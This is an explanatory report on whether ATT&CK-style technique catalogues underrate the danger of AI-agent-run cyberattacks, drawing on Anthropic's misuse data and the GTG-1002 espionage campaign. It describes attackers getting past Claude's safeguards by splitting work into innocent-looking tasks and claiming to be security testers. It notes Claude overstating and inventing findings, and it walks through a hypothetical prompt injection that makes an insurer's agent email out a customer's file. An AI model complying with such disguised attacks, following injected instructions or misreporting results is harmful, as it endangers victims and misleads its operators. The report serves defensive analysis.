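# Do catalogues of attack techniques undercount the danger of autonomous AI agents?

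## What a catalogue of attack techniques records

A catalogue of attack techniques is a list of what attackers do when they break into computer systems. Security teams use these catalogues to describe break-ins in shared terms, check their own defences and, sometimes, judge how dangerous an attacker is. The best known is ATT&CK, a free public catalogue that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, began in 2013. By October 2026, its section on company networks listed 15 tactics and 227 techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

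Each technique in ATT&CK is a single act, such as sending a deceptive email or copying stored passwords. The catalogue is an action-level taxonomy, meaning that it classifies acts rather than the people or systems that perform them. When MITRE began the work, the attackers were people using software. Some now hand much of the job to AI agents, which can carry out many steps of an attack on their own. In June 2026, three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, argued that ATT&CK had not kept up. They wrote in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) that the most dangerous attackers stand out by how they use AI to link the steps of an attack, and that the catalogue had no entry for this.

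### Tactics, techniques and procedures

A small intrusion might begin with an attacker sending an accounts clerk a message that looks like a supplier's invoice. The clerk types her password into a fake login page. The attacker logs in as the clerk and finds out what machines the firm has. On one of them he finds an administrator's password, which he uses to get into the file server. There he gathers the customer records and copies them out.

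A tactic is the attacker's goal at some stage. This intrusion has six: getting in (which ATT&CK calls Initial Access), learning the layout (Discovery), obtaining passwords (Credential Access), reaching other machines (Lateral Movement), gathering data (Collection) and stealing it (Exfiltration). MITRE defines each in a sentence, such as "The adversary is trying to move through your environment" for Lateral Movement. A technique is a way of reaching the goal. Sending the false invoice is phishing, one of several techniques for getting in.

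A procedure is what a particular attacker did to carry out a technique, including the tool they used. Procedures and entries do not match one to one. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes one procedure, a script that takes passwords from a computer's memory, which falls under three entries. So the number of entries in a write-up is not an exact count of the things the attacker did.

Reducing an intrusion to a list of ATT&CK entries also loses the order of events. MITRE explains that ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed sequence, whereas the Cyber Kill Chain, an older model from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has ordered phases. ATT&CK also has pages on hacking groups and particular campaigns, where the text can describe events in order.

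### Agents, tools and scaffolding

An analyst would list the same six techniques for the attack on the accounts clerk's firm whether a person or an autonomous agent carried it out.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI, which stresses that an agent completes tasks independently, and Anthropic, which stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. This report uses "agent" to mean an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results.

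A tool is a function that the model can call. Some tools gather information, for example by reading an email, and others change something, for example by making a bank transfer. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling agents, describes the loop they run in. A control program gives the model its task and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with the next tool call. The program runs the call, adds the result to the record and returns the record to the model, repeating this until the model decides that the task is complete.

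Scaffolding is the code and tools around the model that let it act in this loop; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word in the same sense. Small changes around a model can matter a good deal. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the model and its tools the same and added one short instruction encouraging the agent to stop and report difficulties. Average scores rose on two of the three sets of test tasks and showed no clear trend on the other. Knowing which model an attacker used therefore only partly shows what the agent could do.

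Some definitions of an agent include independence. For example, the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, describes an agent as acting "with little to no human oversight". That is awkward here because agents differ in how much oversight they have, and one that asks permission before every step is still an agent. It is cleaner to treat autonomy as an agent-level property, a feature of the agent and its deployment that can vary. Other agent-level properties include the range of tools an agent can access and its authority to make decisions without approval.

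### What people use the list for

Whether it matters that a catalogue leaves out the actor depends on what the catalogue is used for. ATT&CK was originally meant to give attackers' behaviour common names. Its design paper, *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), describes it as a taxonomy of individual actions that both offence and defence understand. For that purpose, it is not a flaw that "phishing" means the same thing whoever does it.

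Security teams also use the catalogue to check coverage, meaning which techniques their defences would detect. They usually show this on a heatmap, a chart of techniques with the covered ones in green. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, points out that two organisations can mark the same technique green while having very different defences against it, since one technique can have many distinct forms. If a technique has eight known forms and a team can detect two, she would record 2/8. A case study of a real group's behaviour by MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, where Feffer works, also found that high technique coverage can hide gaps in detection. Strom and colleagues had already warned against treating the catalogue as a checklist to complete.

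Judging danger is a different use of a catalogue. An analyst counts the techniques in an operation, or gives each one a weight and adds up the weights, and treats the total as a sign of how dangerous the attacker is. ATT&CK's designers did not offer it for this purpose; Strom and colleagues contrast it with models that score vulnerabilities or calculate risk. Nobody seems to have measured how common this practice is. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) states that security teams have traditionally looked at how many techniques an attacker uses, but cites no survey. Working software contains at least one example, a detection rule in Splunk's *Analytics Story* on the hacking group Volt Typhoon that adds up the risk scores of suspicious events and counts the distinct tactics and techniques among them. Such a rule helps decide when to alert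 an analyst, which is a more modest task than judging how dangerous an attacker is.

### Coverage gap, ranking failure, undercount

Anthropic's complaint about ATT&CK runs together faults that need different evidence.

A *coverage gap* is an important behaviour that has no entry in the catalogue. Guru and colleagues report one such gap, orchestration by an AI model, in which the model chooses, orders and carries out the steps of an operation. They also report that all 13,873 malicious actions in their data fitted existing entries. These findings are compatible because the catalogue covers each action but not the way the attacker combined them.

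A measure is a rule that turns a list of entries into a number. Let *m(x)* be the number it assigns to operation *x*, and let *H(x)* be the operation's expected harm, which is the average harm over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A *ranking failure* occurs when the measure does not score the more harmful of two operations higher, that is, when *H(x)* > *H(y)* but *m(x)* ≤ *m(y)*. The main example in Guru and colleagues has this form. GTG-1002, their label for the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, used 30 techniques and received the maximum risk score of 100. Several actors with low risk scores used more than 30. If Anthropic's score is roughly right, counting techniques ranks those actors above a far more dangerous one.

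To say that a measure *undercounts* danger is a stronger claim. It means that the measure is below the real danger on average across a whole class of operations, so the average of *m(x)* − *H(x)* is negative. This makes sense only if the measure and the harm share a scale, such as expected losses in dollars. Anthropic moves to this stronger claim when it writes that the number of techniques "underplays" how dangerous GTG-1002 was. But a count of thirty techniques can't be too low until somebody decides how much danger thirty techniques stand for.

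Each of these faults can occur without the others. Suppose a catalogue has no entry for demanding a ransom, and every gang that locks a victim's files also demands one. A measure can assign the harm from both to the entry for locking files and still be right every time, so the only fault is the coverage gap.

For a pure ranking failure, let every act have its entry, and let two gangs do identical things, one to a bakery and one to a hospital, with expected harm of $1 million and $9 million. A measure that assigns $5 million to both puts them level, though it is correct on average across the pair. (For hospitals alone it is an undercount. The choice of class matters, and it will matter again for agents.)

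Old weights can easily produce a pure undercount, in which every figure is too low but the ranking is correct. If somebody set the weights when break-ins cost half as much, operations that do $2 million, $4 million and $6 million of harm are scored at $1 million, $2 million and $3 million.

### The argument in premises

The case against judging danger by techniques starts from three premises.

1. An action-level measure depends only on which techniques occur.
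2. Two operations can share their techniques and differ in order, pace and who decides.
3. Those differences change expected harm.

The measure therefore gives equal values to unequal dangers. Let *T(x)* be the set of techniques used in operation *x*. By premise 1, *m(x)* = *f*(*T(x)*) for some rule *f*. By premises 2 and 3, there are two operations *x* and *y* with *T(x)* = *T(y)* and *H(x)* > *H(y)*. Then *m(x)* = *m(y)* for any *f*. Better weights cannot fix this, because they are applied to the set of techniques, which is the same for both operations.

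Premise 1 is close to a definition, and it is unclear how many real measures fit it. Splunk's rule fits only in part. Its count of distinct techniques fits, but its sum of risk scores can rise when an attacker repeats a technique. An analyst who reads the whole incident report before forming a view is not using an action-level measure, so the argument does not apply to her.

On premise 2, Strom and colleagues advise against identifying a group by its techniques alone, because many groups share them. AI strengthens the case for this advice. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) instructed AI agents to imitate five known hacking groups, and in ten successful intrusions 55 to 80% of the observed techniques matched the imitated group's ATT&CK profile. Adding an entry for AI orchestration, as Guru and colleagues propose, would stop an agent's list from matching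 a human team's, but it would not show whether the agent had three targets or three hundred, since an entry is either on the list or off it.

Premise 3 needs some account of where expected harm comes from. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model the yearly harm from a type of attack with four factors. In simplified form,

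expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

Murray and colleagues use the ATT&CK steps to estimate the probability that an attack succeeds. The number of attempts is a separate factor, which a list of techniques does not contain. They estimated that AI raised risk through all four factors, with none dominant. Their figures come from cybersecurity experts and language models playing experts, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

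The argument needs a further premise to show that technique-based measures underrate the danger of agents, because two operations can receive equal values that are both too high. For example, a cautious analyst might assign every list of techniques the harm done by the worst operation that ever used it, and would then overrate nearly every operation.

4. The measure's builders calibrated it on human-run operations, and agents tend to be more dangerous than people for the same list.

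Calibrating a measure means setting its values to match the harm in past cases. If people ran those past cases, the value for a list is the average harm that people did with it. If agents do more harm on average with the same list, the measure underestimates the harm from agents as a class, much as the $5 million figure did for hospitals. This conclusion depends on both halves of premise 4. If the past cases already include many agents, the shortfall shrinks. If agents fail more often than people do, the measure may even overstate their danger.

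Murray and colleagues avoid the problem by first estimating a baseline with little or no use of AI, then separately estimating what AI adds. They estimate that the AI systems of the time raised risk above the baseline in seven of nine scenarios. This supports premise 4 only weakly, because the estimates concern AI assistance in general and do not compare agents with people over a fixed list of techniques.

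### Operations A and B

The premises are easier to test with two imaginary operations. In both, the attacker tries to copy confidential records from mid-sized companies using the same ten techniques, one for each of ten tactics. The attacker studies the target, sets up accounts and servers, gets in, runs code, secures a foothold, steals passwords, maps the network, moves to other machines, gathers the records and sends them out. A small human team carries out operation A against one company, while an agent carries out operation B against thirty.

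The number of distinct techniques is ten for both A and B, and any weighted sum over distinct techniques is also equal. Counting every occurrence could distinguish them, with up to 300 for B, but only someone who can see all thirty victims could do that, because each company sees only its own ten.

A and B differ in several ways at once, so each difference needs to be considered separately. If B were worse only because it has thirty targets, a human team with thirty targets would be just as bad, and the agent itself would have added no danger.

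| Property | What may differ between A and B | Premise it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Chaining | How the result of one step becomes the means to the next | 2 (order) and 3 (harm) |
| Speed | How long each company's intrusion takes | 2 (pace) and 3 |
| Number of targets | One company or thirty | 3 |
| Degree of autonomy | How far the work proceeds without a person directing or approving steps | 2 (who decides) and 4 (agents against people) |
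| Tool breadth | Which tools and systems the attacker can reach | 3 |
| Decision authority | Which decisions the agent may carry out without approval | 2 (who decides) and 3 |

Severity scores are the numbers or grades that security teams give to vulnerabilities and incidents. They matter to premise 1 because the argument may not apply to a score based on more than the list of techniques.

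## A year of AI-assisted attacks, counted by technique

In a June 2026 study, Guru and colleagues built a risk score that draws on much more than a list of techniques. Across 832 attackers, it agreed poorly with a plain count of techniques. If Anthropic's score is roughly right, this is good evidence that counting techniques is a bad way to rank attackers who use AI. It is much weaker evidence for Anthropic's explanation that the count misses orchestration.

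### The 832 accounts

Anthropic banned these accounts from Claude between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. It banned others for the same reason, but Guru and colleagues kept only those with enough detail about the user's activity to map it onto ATT&CK. For each account they produced a summary of the activity, picked out the techniques in it and matched them to version 18 of the catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations across all 14 of that version's tactics and 482 different entries. (The 482 include sub-techniques, which are narrower variants of a technique, so the figure can exceed the 227 techniques that ATT&CK lists for company networks.)

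Everyone in the data used Claude and got caught. Because detail was needed, accounts that did a lot, or that investigators looked at closely, were probably also more likely to be included. If so, the accounts differ from one another less than attackers in general do, which would weaken any correlation across them.

An entry on one of these lists does not mean the attacker carried out the technique. An early version of the data appeared in the *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of data breaches. Verizon explains that the data cover attackers who had Claude either perform a technique or write code for one. Someone who asked for thirty kinds of malicious code and never attacked anybody could have thirty entries. The lists also leave out whatever an attacker did without Claude.

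A defender who writes up a break-in lists what happened on the defender's own network, whether or not the attacker used AI. That list probably differs a good deal from a list of what attackers used Claude for. Attackers most often used Claude to write malware (560 accounts, or 67%), while only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement. Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026), in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, concluded that attackers still use AI mostly on their own machines, where defenders can't see it. Their employer, Vectra AI, sells tools for detecting attacks.

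### How ARiES works

Guru and colleagues call their score ARiES, short for AI Risk Enablement Score. It runs from 0 to 100 and has three parts.

- **Threat** (0 to 35 points) covers how clear the user's intent is, how skilled they are, what threat intelligence shows about them and how they try to avoid detection. Claude grades the skill from the user's prompts and tool use.
- **Vulnerability** (0 to 35) covers how far the model can help with the harm in question and how risky the interface is. Agentic coding tools and the API, which lets other programs call the model, earn the most points because they can automate actions.
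- **Impact** (0 to 30) combines the scores of Anthropic's safety classifiers with investigators' assessments of the actual or potential consequences.

The traditional security formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so if any of them is zero, the total is zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack missing any of the three fails. Guru and colleagues add the parts instead, because they want to find the people who deserve a defender's attention even when one part is absent or unknown. In one of their two examples, an inexperienced user with no ill intent accidentally produces a working exploit while playing with a coding agent. In the other, a user who clearly intends harm gets working malware, but there is no sign yet of a victim.

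The table shows made-up scores for both users and for a third person, an intruder already inside a company's network. The last column is calculated by dividing each part of the score by its maximum and multiplying the fractions together, then by 100. The intruder's result is therefore 21/35 × 21/35 × 18/30 × 100, or about 22.

| User | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
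| Novice with an accidental exploit | 0 | 28 | 18 | 46 | 0 |
| Malware author with no known victim | 35 | 28 | 0 | 63 | 0 |
| Intruder inside one company | 21 | 21 | 18 | 60 | 22 |

Multiplying makes the first two users disappear, which Guru and colleagues wanted to avoid. But adding ranks the malware author, who has hurt nobody yet, above the intruder. Guru and colleagues accept this drawback, and write that their scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

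A ranking failure is a mistake about expected harm, which ARiES does not estimate. A disagreement between the technique count and ARiES therefore shows only that the count differs from Anthropic's judgement of which attackers are worrying. Guru and colleagues did not check either measure against victims' losses.

### What the count predicts

The median account had 16 techniques. Across all accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the ARiES score was 0.27, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. About 7% of the variation in scores (0.27 squared) is associated with the number of techniques.

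If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.27 means that when two accounts are picked at random, the one with more techniques has the higher score about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If ARiES ranked attackers correctly, counting techniques would put about four in ten pairs in the wrong order.

Technical skill predicted an account's ARiES score little better. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score, since a score that includes skill is bound to correlate with it, and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score. Removing skill hardly changed the ranking of the 832 accounts and left the top six in the same order. Skilled attackers also used only a few more techniques, with the most skilled averaging about 20 and the least skilled about 16, according to Anthropic.

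Which techniques an account used mattered more. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had a mean score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group, and Guru and colleagues found no other technique that was nearly as strong a predictor. Other techniques that intruders use inside a live network, such as extracting stored passwords, were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole group. Targeted phishing was about equally common among the highest- and lowest-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues conclude that the attackers who got the most from AI "simply used Claude for more hands-on techniques", and did not necessarily use it across many stages of an attack.

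That conclusion supports action-level measures, because they can give lateral movement a heavy weight and phishing a light one. A weighted list might therefore work even though a plain count fails, but it is harder to say how well. Lateral movement cannot help to rank the 778 accounts that lack it. Part of its link with ARiES may also come from how ARiES is scored, because someone moving around a real company's network causes consequences that an investigator can see and score as impact.

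### More medium-risk attackers

Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts that ARiES rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%, but the median number of techniques stayed at 16. The mix of techniques shifted slightly towards work inside a victim's network. Use of Claude to find user accounts there rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

Part of the rise may not come from attackers becoming more dangerous. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of it. The vulnerability part of ARiES also depends on what the model can do, so a more capable Claude could raise people's scores even if their requests stayed the same.

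The cut-off between low and medium risk also exaggerates the change. Most accounts were low risk in the first half and medium in the second, so the cut-off must be near the middle of the scores, where a small shift moves many accounts across it. If the scores formed a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points (an assumed figure), adding six points to each account's score would produce the whole jump.

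Verizon had data on 793 of the attackers, covering the first 11 months, and reports that Anthropic rated less than 1% of them, at most seven people, high or critical. Any claim about what makes the most dangerous attackers different therefore rests on a very small group.

Verizon also asked whether AI was helping attackers do unusual things. It used MITRE's list of known malicious software and attack tools to count how many could perform each technique in the data. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known tool or none. Verizon concluded that AI is mainly automating and scaling up techniques that defenders already know how to detect. If that is right, the techniques are mostly familiar, and AI is changing how fast and how widely they are used, and by whom. Premises 2 and 3 depend on roughly this being true.

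As Verizon points out, though, the data could not have revealed wholly new techniques, because Anthropic sorted everything into ATT&CK's existing entries. This also somewhat weakens the finding that all 13,873 observations fitted the catalogue, because the researchers were looking for catalogued techniques and could have left out behaviour that matched none of them.

Verizon's breach records allow a rare comparison between attackers' use of AI and what happened to victims. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, but Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that it was the way in for 16% of breaches, the same share as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. The comparison is rough, since the breach records stop in November 2025 and phishing's share can stay flat while the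 number of breaches grows. Still, heavy use of AI for a technique is a poor guide to how much extra harm the technique does.

### GTG-1002

Anthropic's argument about orchestration depends heavily on the espionage campaign by GTG-1002. The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group and described it two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the attackers got into a handful of them.

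The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it to ordinary security-testing tools, most of them open source. The framework broke the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. The work divided roughly as follows.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
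|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems in parallel | Gave general direction |
| Breaking in | Found weaknesses, then wrote and tested attack code | Approved the move to a live attack |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and keys and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed them and authorised access to sensitive systems |
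| Stealing data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Documented the whole operation | Used the records to decide what to do next |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. At its busiest, Claude carried out several operations per second, which no person could do by hand. Claude's share of the important decisions was smaller, because people chose every target and approved the break-ins and the thefts.

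Claude also held the attackers back by often overstating its findings and sometimes inventing them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These mistakes are relevant to premise 4, that agents tend to do more harm than people with the same techniques. The GTG-1002 case is not enough to test this premise, because nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations a skilled human team would have broken into.

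It is also unclear how much of the orchestration Claude did. Anthropic says Claude broke the attack into tasks, but also calls it an "execution engine" inside a larger framework, and says the framework's own logic tracked progress and moved the attack from one phase to the next. If conventional code handled much of the sequencing, the campaign is a less clear example of a model choosing and ordering the steps of an attack.

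### Outside doubts

Briefly's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* summarises a news item reporting doubts about Anthropic's estimate that the campaign was 80 to 90% autonomous. Anthropic inferred this from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity. It published none of the underlying logs, so outsiders cannot recalculate the figure.

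The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* compared Anthropic unfavourably with the security firm Volexity, which a month earlier had described another suspected Chinese group using AI. Volexity published indicators of compromise, which are traces such as malicious web addresses that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have targeted them. Anthropic's 13-page report included none, so outsiders could not look for the campaign in their own records. The complaint is reasonable, but it does not show that Anthropic's account was wrong. Anthropic could see the requests reaching its own model, and it published failures that made the operation look less impressive.

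MITRE has since added the campaign to version 19 of ATT&CK, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*. The entry cites only Anthropic's publications, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Whether orchestration explains the score

GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, a profile Guru and colleagues call comparable to that of dozens of medium-risk attackers. They attribute the group's maximum score of 100 to how it used an agent to chain techniques together.

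The score cannot show this, because none of the components that Guru and colleagues list measures chaining directly. ARiES adds its three parts, so a score of 100 requires full marks on all of them. A state-sponsored group with clear intent, strong skills and victims in several governments would get most of the points even if a person had typed every command. Orchestration may well have helped the group reach those victims, and so earned it impact points indirectly, but the score does not separate that contribution from the rest.

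The score gives points for agentic interfaces, which is the closest it comes to rewarding autonomy. Even with those points, Guru and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in risk between people who used only the chat interface, the API or agentic coding tools. Claude Code users should have scored higher if automation were what made attackers dangerous, so this result counts against the orchestration claim, but only slightly. About 80% of the accounts had used Claude Code, which leaves few for comparison, and most people with access to an agent never build anything like GTG-1002's framework around it.

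There are simpler explanations for why several low-risk attackers had longer lists than GTG-1002. GTG-1002 carried out its techniques against real organisations, while others may only have asked for code. Its list also contained unusual items. Guru and colleagues mention three techniques as signs of how agentic the group was: logging in to other machines remotely, exploiting services on them and packaging stolen data. Fewer than 12 of the 832 accounts used Claude for remote logins and similar services.

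Suppose a measure gives five points to each of those three techniques and one point to every other technique. GTG-1002 scores 15 + 27 = 42, and an attacker with 32 common techniques scores 32, although a plain count would rank that attacker higher. These weights were chosen to fit a known answer and might do badly on the next case, but they show that an action-level measure can rank GTG-1002 correctly even though the count does not. The argument from premises 1 to 3 needs two operations with the same techniques and different expected harm. Guru and colleagues report that other attackers used a similar number of techniques across a similar number of tactics, which is a much looser match.

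A fair test would compare attackers who used an agent to chain the steps with attackers who did not, where both groups had similar lists of techniques, similar backing and live victims. Anthropic may have enough data to try a version of this, though the groups would be tiny because there are so few high-risk accounts. Verizon makes the same point about chaining, but its evidence is Anthropic's November 2025 report, so it is not a second source.

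### Later campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and that anyone can now download software that reproduces much of the scaffolding.

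In one case, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and used that access to steal data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. In another case, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations, using a lead agent to divide reconnaissance and other tasks among many subagents. People in these operations still tended to choose the targets and review what the agents had stolen.

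These cases make it hard to dismiss GTG-1002 as a one-off, but they are weaker evidence that technique lists underrate agents. Anthropic chose them as the most notable and novel activity it had found, so readers can learn little from them about how often agent-run attacks fail. There is also no matched group of human-run attacks to compare them with. In the ShinyHunters case, the attackers broke into a software provider to reach its customers, which is an old idea, and a skilled human team with the same access might have robbed the same 200 companies more slowly.

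## How the main catalogues describe AI agents

Guru and colleagues criticized version 18 of ATT&CK, and MITRE has released two newer versions since. The current one has entries for attackers who use AI and for attackers who trick a victim's AI, but apparently still none for an operation that an AI agent runs from step to step. Lists written for AI cover agents in much more detail, but mostly agents that companies deploy. Neither these lists nor ATT&CK covers the attacker's own agent well, and that is the kind that worried Anthropic.

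### ATT&CK from version 18 to version 20

Version 18 of MITRE ATT&CK, released in October 2025, had an entry for obtaining AI tools, alongside others for obtaining malware and similar resources. An analyst could use the entry to record that an attacker had gained access to a model, but not what the model then did. AI was a minor part of the release, and MITRE's biggest changes were to its advice on detecting each technique.

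Version 19, released in April 2026, added two more AI entries. Query Public AI Services covers attackers who query publicly available AI while researching a target, according to the entry's text as reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's changelog. Generate Content covers making material for later use in an attack. SCYTHE, which sells attack-simulation software, takes these additions as a sign that attackers already do both, because MITRE does not add techniques on speculation. The release also included a campaign page for GTG-1002, numbered C0062 according to Hermes Codex, a personal site on security.

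All three entries treat AI as a tool that a person uses for a single task. One covers an attacker who asks a chatbot which software a company uses, and another covers an attacker who has a model draft a fake invoice. Neither entry would help an analyst identify an agent that worked for hours inside a network.

Version 20 followed on 13 October 2026. MITRE describes some of its new techniques as "AI-focused and AI-enabled" and added a campaign page for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Orchestration could have been among the new techniques, so they are worth checking.

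Between versions 19 and 20, MITRE's totals for company networks rose from 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques to 227 and 479. MITRE lists no removals from that part of the catalogue, which means nine additions. Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study guide, also counts nine. They include these seven:

- Direct Prompt Injection and Indirect Prompt Injection, which are ways of feeding an AI system instructions that its owner did not intend. In the direct form the attacker addresses the system, and in the indirect form he hides the instructions in something it will read.
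- Anti-Automation Evasion, which MITRE places among the ways of staying hidden, and its two sub-techniques.
- One new sub-technique for putting attack tools in place before they are needed, and one for disabling security tools.

*MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), a Japanese news report on the release, names two other techniques, the theft of data through AI agents and the theft of app-specific passwords, which attackers use to get round multi-factor authentication. That brings the total to nine, none of which is orchestration. The entry on data theft comes closest, but it covers a single act and probably concerns the victim's own agent, as a similar entry in ATLAS does. MITRE also revised some older entries in version 20. One may now mention agents, but that would not give orchestration its own identifier.

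The gap that Guru and colleagues reported in version 18 still seems to exist, and the campaign pages only partly fill it. An analyst can cite C0062 for GTG-1002's operation, but has no entry to cite for that kind of operation and cannot search the catalogue for every campaign that an agent ran.

### MITRE's reasons

MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations". This rule excludes hypothetical attacks. But MITRE accepted the GTG-1002 campaign as a real observation in April, so the rule can't be why orchestration has no entry.

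A better explanation is that orchestration does not fit ATT&CK's idea of a technique. When a technique serves two goals, MITRE lists it under both, as it does with the use of stolen but valid accounts. Orchestration serves every goal the attacker has, so it would appear in all 15 columns of the chart and label the whole operation. MITRE could instead list it once, under preparation, as building an attack framework. That entry would record that the attacker had built something, but not how much the agent then did alone.

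MITRE's broader reason, as summarised in Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), is that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper while "the underlying actions remain the same". Verizon's comparison with known malware supports this. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that research released around the Black Hat conference in August reached a similar conclusion.

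This is a good reason not to rewrite the catalogue. It is also most of the critics' own argument, since premise 2 depends on the acts staying the same. Attacks that take fewer resources should also lead to more attackers and more attempts per attacker, two of the four factors in Murray and colleagues' model. MITRE and Anthropic largely agree about the facts here but disagree about whether the catalogue should reflect them.

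(The claim holds better for AI as a tool than for AI as a target. Nobody could inject a prompt into a company's assistant before companies had assistants, and MITRE added two techniques for it.)

Most security teams want the catalogue for detection. Version 20 has 703 detection strategies for company networks and 1,770 analytics, which are more specific instructions for spotting a technique. An analytic that catches someone extracting passwords from a computer's memory works just as well whether a person or an agent is doing it. If MITRE split every technique into a human version and an agent version, the list would grow from 227 to 454. Defenders would often be unable to choose between the two versions because, unlike Anthropic in the GTG-1002 case, they see only the commands and not who is directing the work.

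Changing entries also creates work for everyone who relies on them. Bergeron and Robbins (2025) point out in *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID* that tools built on ATT&CK are usually tied to the version that was current when they were built, while MITRE updates the catalogue twice a year. In version 19, for example, MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, and in the process replaced a widely used technique, Impair Defenses, with a new one under a new number. Hermes Codex tells teams to immediately update any detection rules that point to the old number.

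Stability is a strong argument against reorganising ATT&CK around agents, but a weak one against adding a single entry. Existing rules would still refer to the same entries after an addition, and MITRE added nine entries in October.

### ATLAS and the victim's agent

ATLAS is MITRE's separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its structure comes from ATT&CK, but the target is the AI system. For example, ATLAS defines Initial Access as "The adversary is trying to gain access to the AI system," whereas in ATT&CK the attacker is trying to get into a network.

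MITRE admits techniques to ATLAS on weaker evidence than it requires for ATT&CK. It gives each ATLAS technique a maturity level, which shows whether researchers have found it feasible, somebody has demonstrated it on a realistic system, or real attackers have used it. Accepting weaker evidence suits a young field in which researchers often find attacks before criminals do, but it also means that ATLAS may include techniques that have never harmed anyone.

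ATLAS added its first 14 agent-focused techniques and sub-techniques in 2025 through a collaboration with Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. The catalogue has grown quickly since then, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense says its own project contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques.

Suppose an insurer has an agent that reads claims letters, looks up customers and sends emails. A fraudster hides instructions in a letter, and the agent emails him another customer's file. An analyst using MITRE's ATLAS would record a prompt injection, followed by *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, which MITRE defines as using an agent's tools to send data to the attacker. MITRE notes that such a theft can look like a legitimate action, as it would here because the insurer's agent routinely sends emails.

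ATLAS describes this incident well, and version 20 of ATT&CK can now describe it too, with its entries for indirect prompt injection and for data theft through agents. But neither catalogue has a place to record that the agent could reach every customer's file or send an email without asking anyone. If the insurer's agent could open only the file of the customer who wrote in, the list of attempted techniques would be the same, but the fraudster would get much less.

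ATLAS mentions these properties in an unexpected place, the technique Discover AI Agent Configuration, in which an attacker finds out how an agent is set up. One variant covers the agent's tools, and another covers its activation triggers, the events that set it to work. So MITRE recognises that attackers care about what an agent can reach and what makes it act. But the entry records only that an attacker looked for this information, not what the attacker found.

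An attack's ATLAS entry also stays the same whichever model the agent uses. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) has begun building test attacks for AI systems, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots, and its code lets testers choose the model. A tester who runs the same attack on two models may see it succeed on one and fail on the other.

### OWASP's ten risks and MIT's repository

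OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its list of common web vulnerabilities, published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. It wrote the list for people who build and run agents, and the entries are broad classes of risk. In plain words, they are:

1. an attacker changing the agent's goal;
2. misuse of the agent's tools;
3. abuse of its identity and privileges;
4. compromised components from suppliers;
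5. unexpected running of code;
6. poisoned memory or context;
7. insecure communication between agents;
8. failures that cascade from one agent to others;
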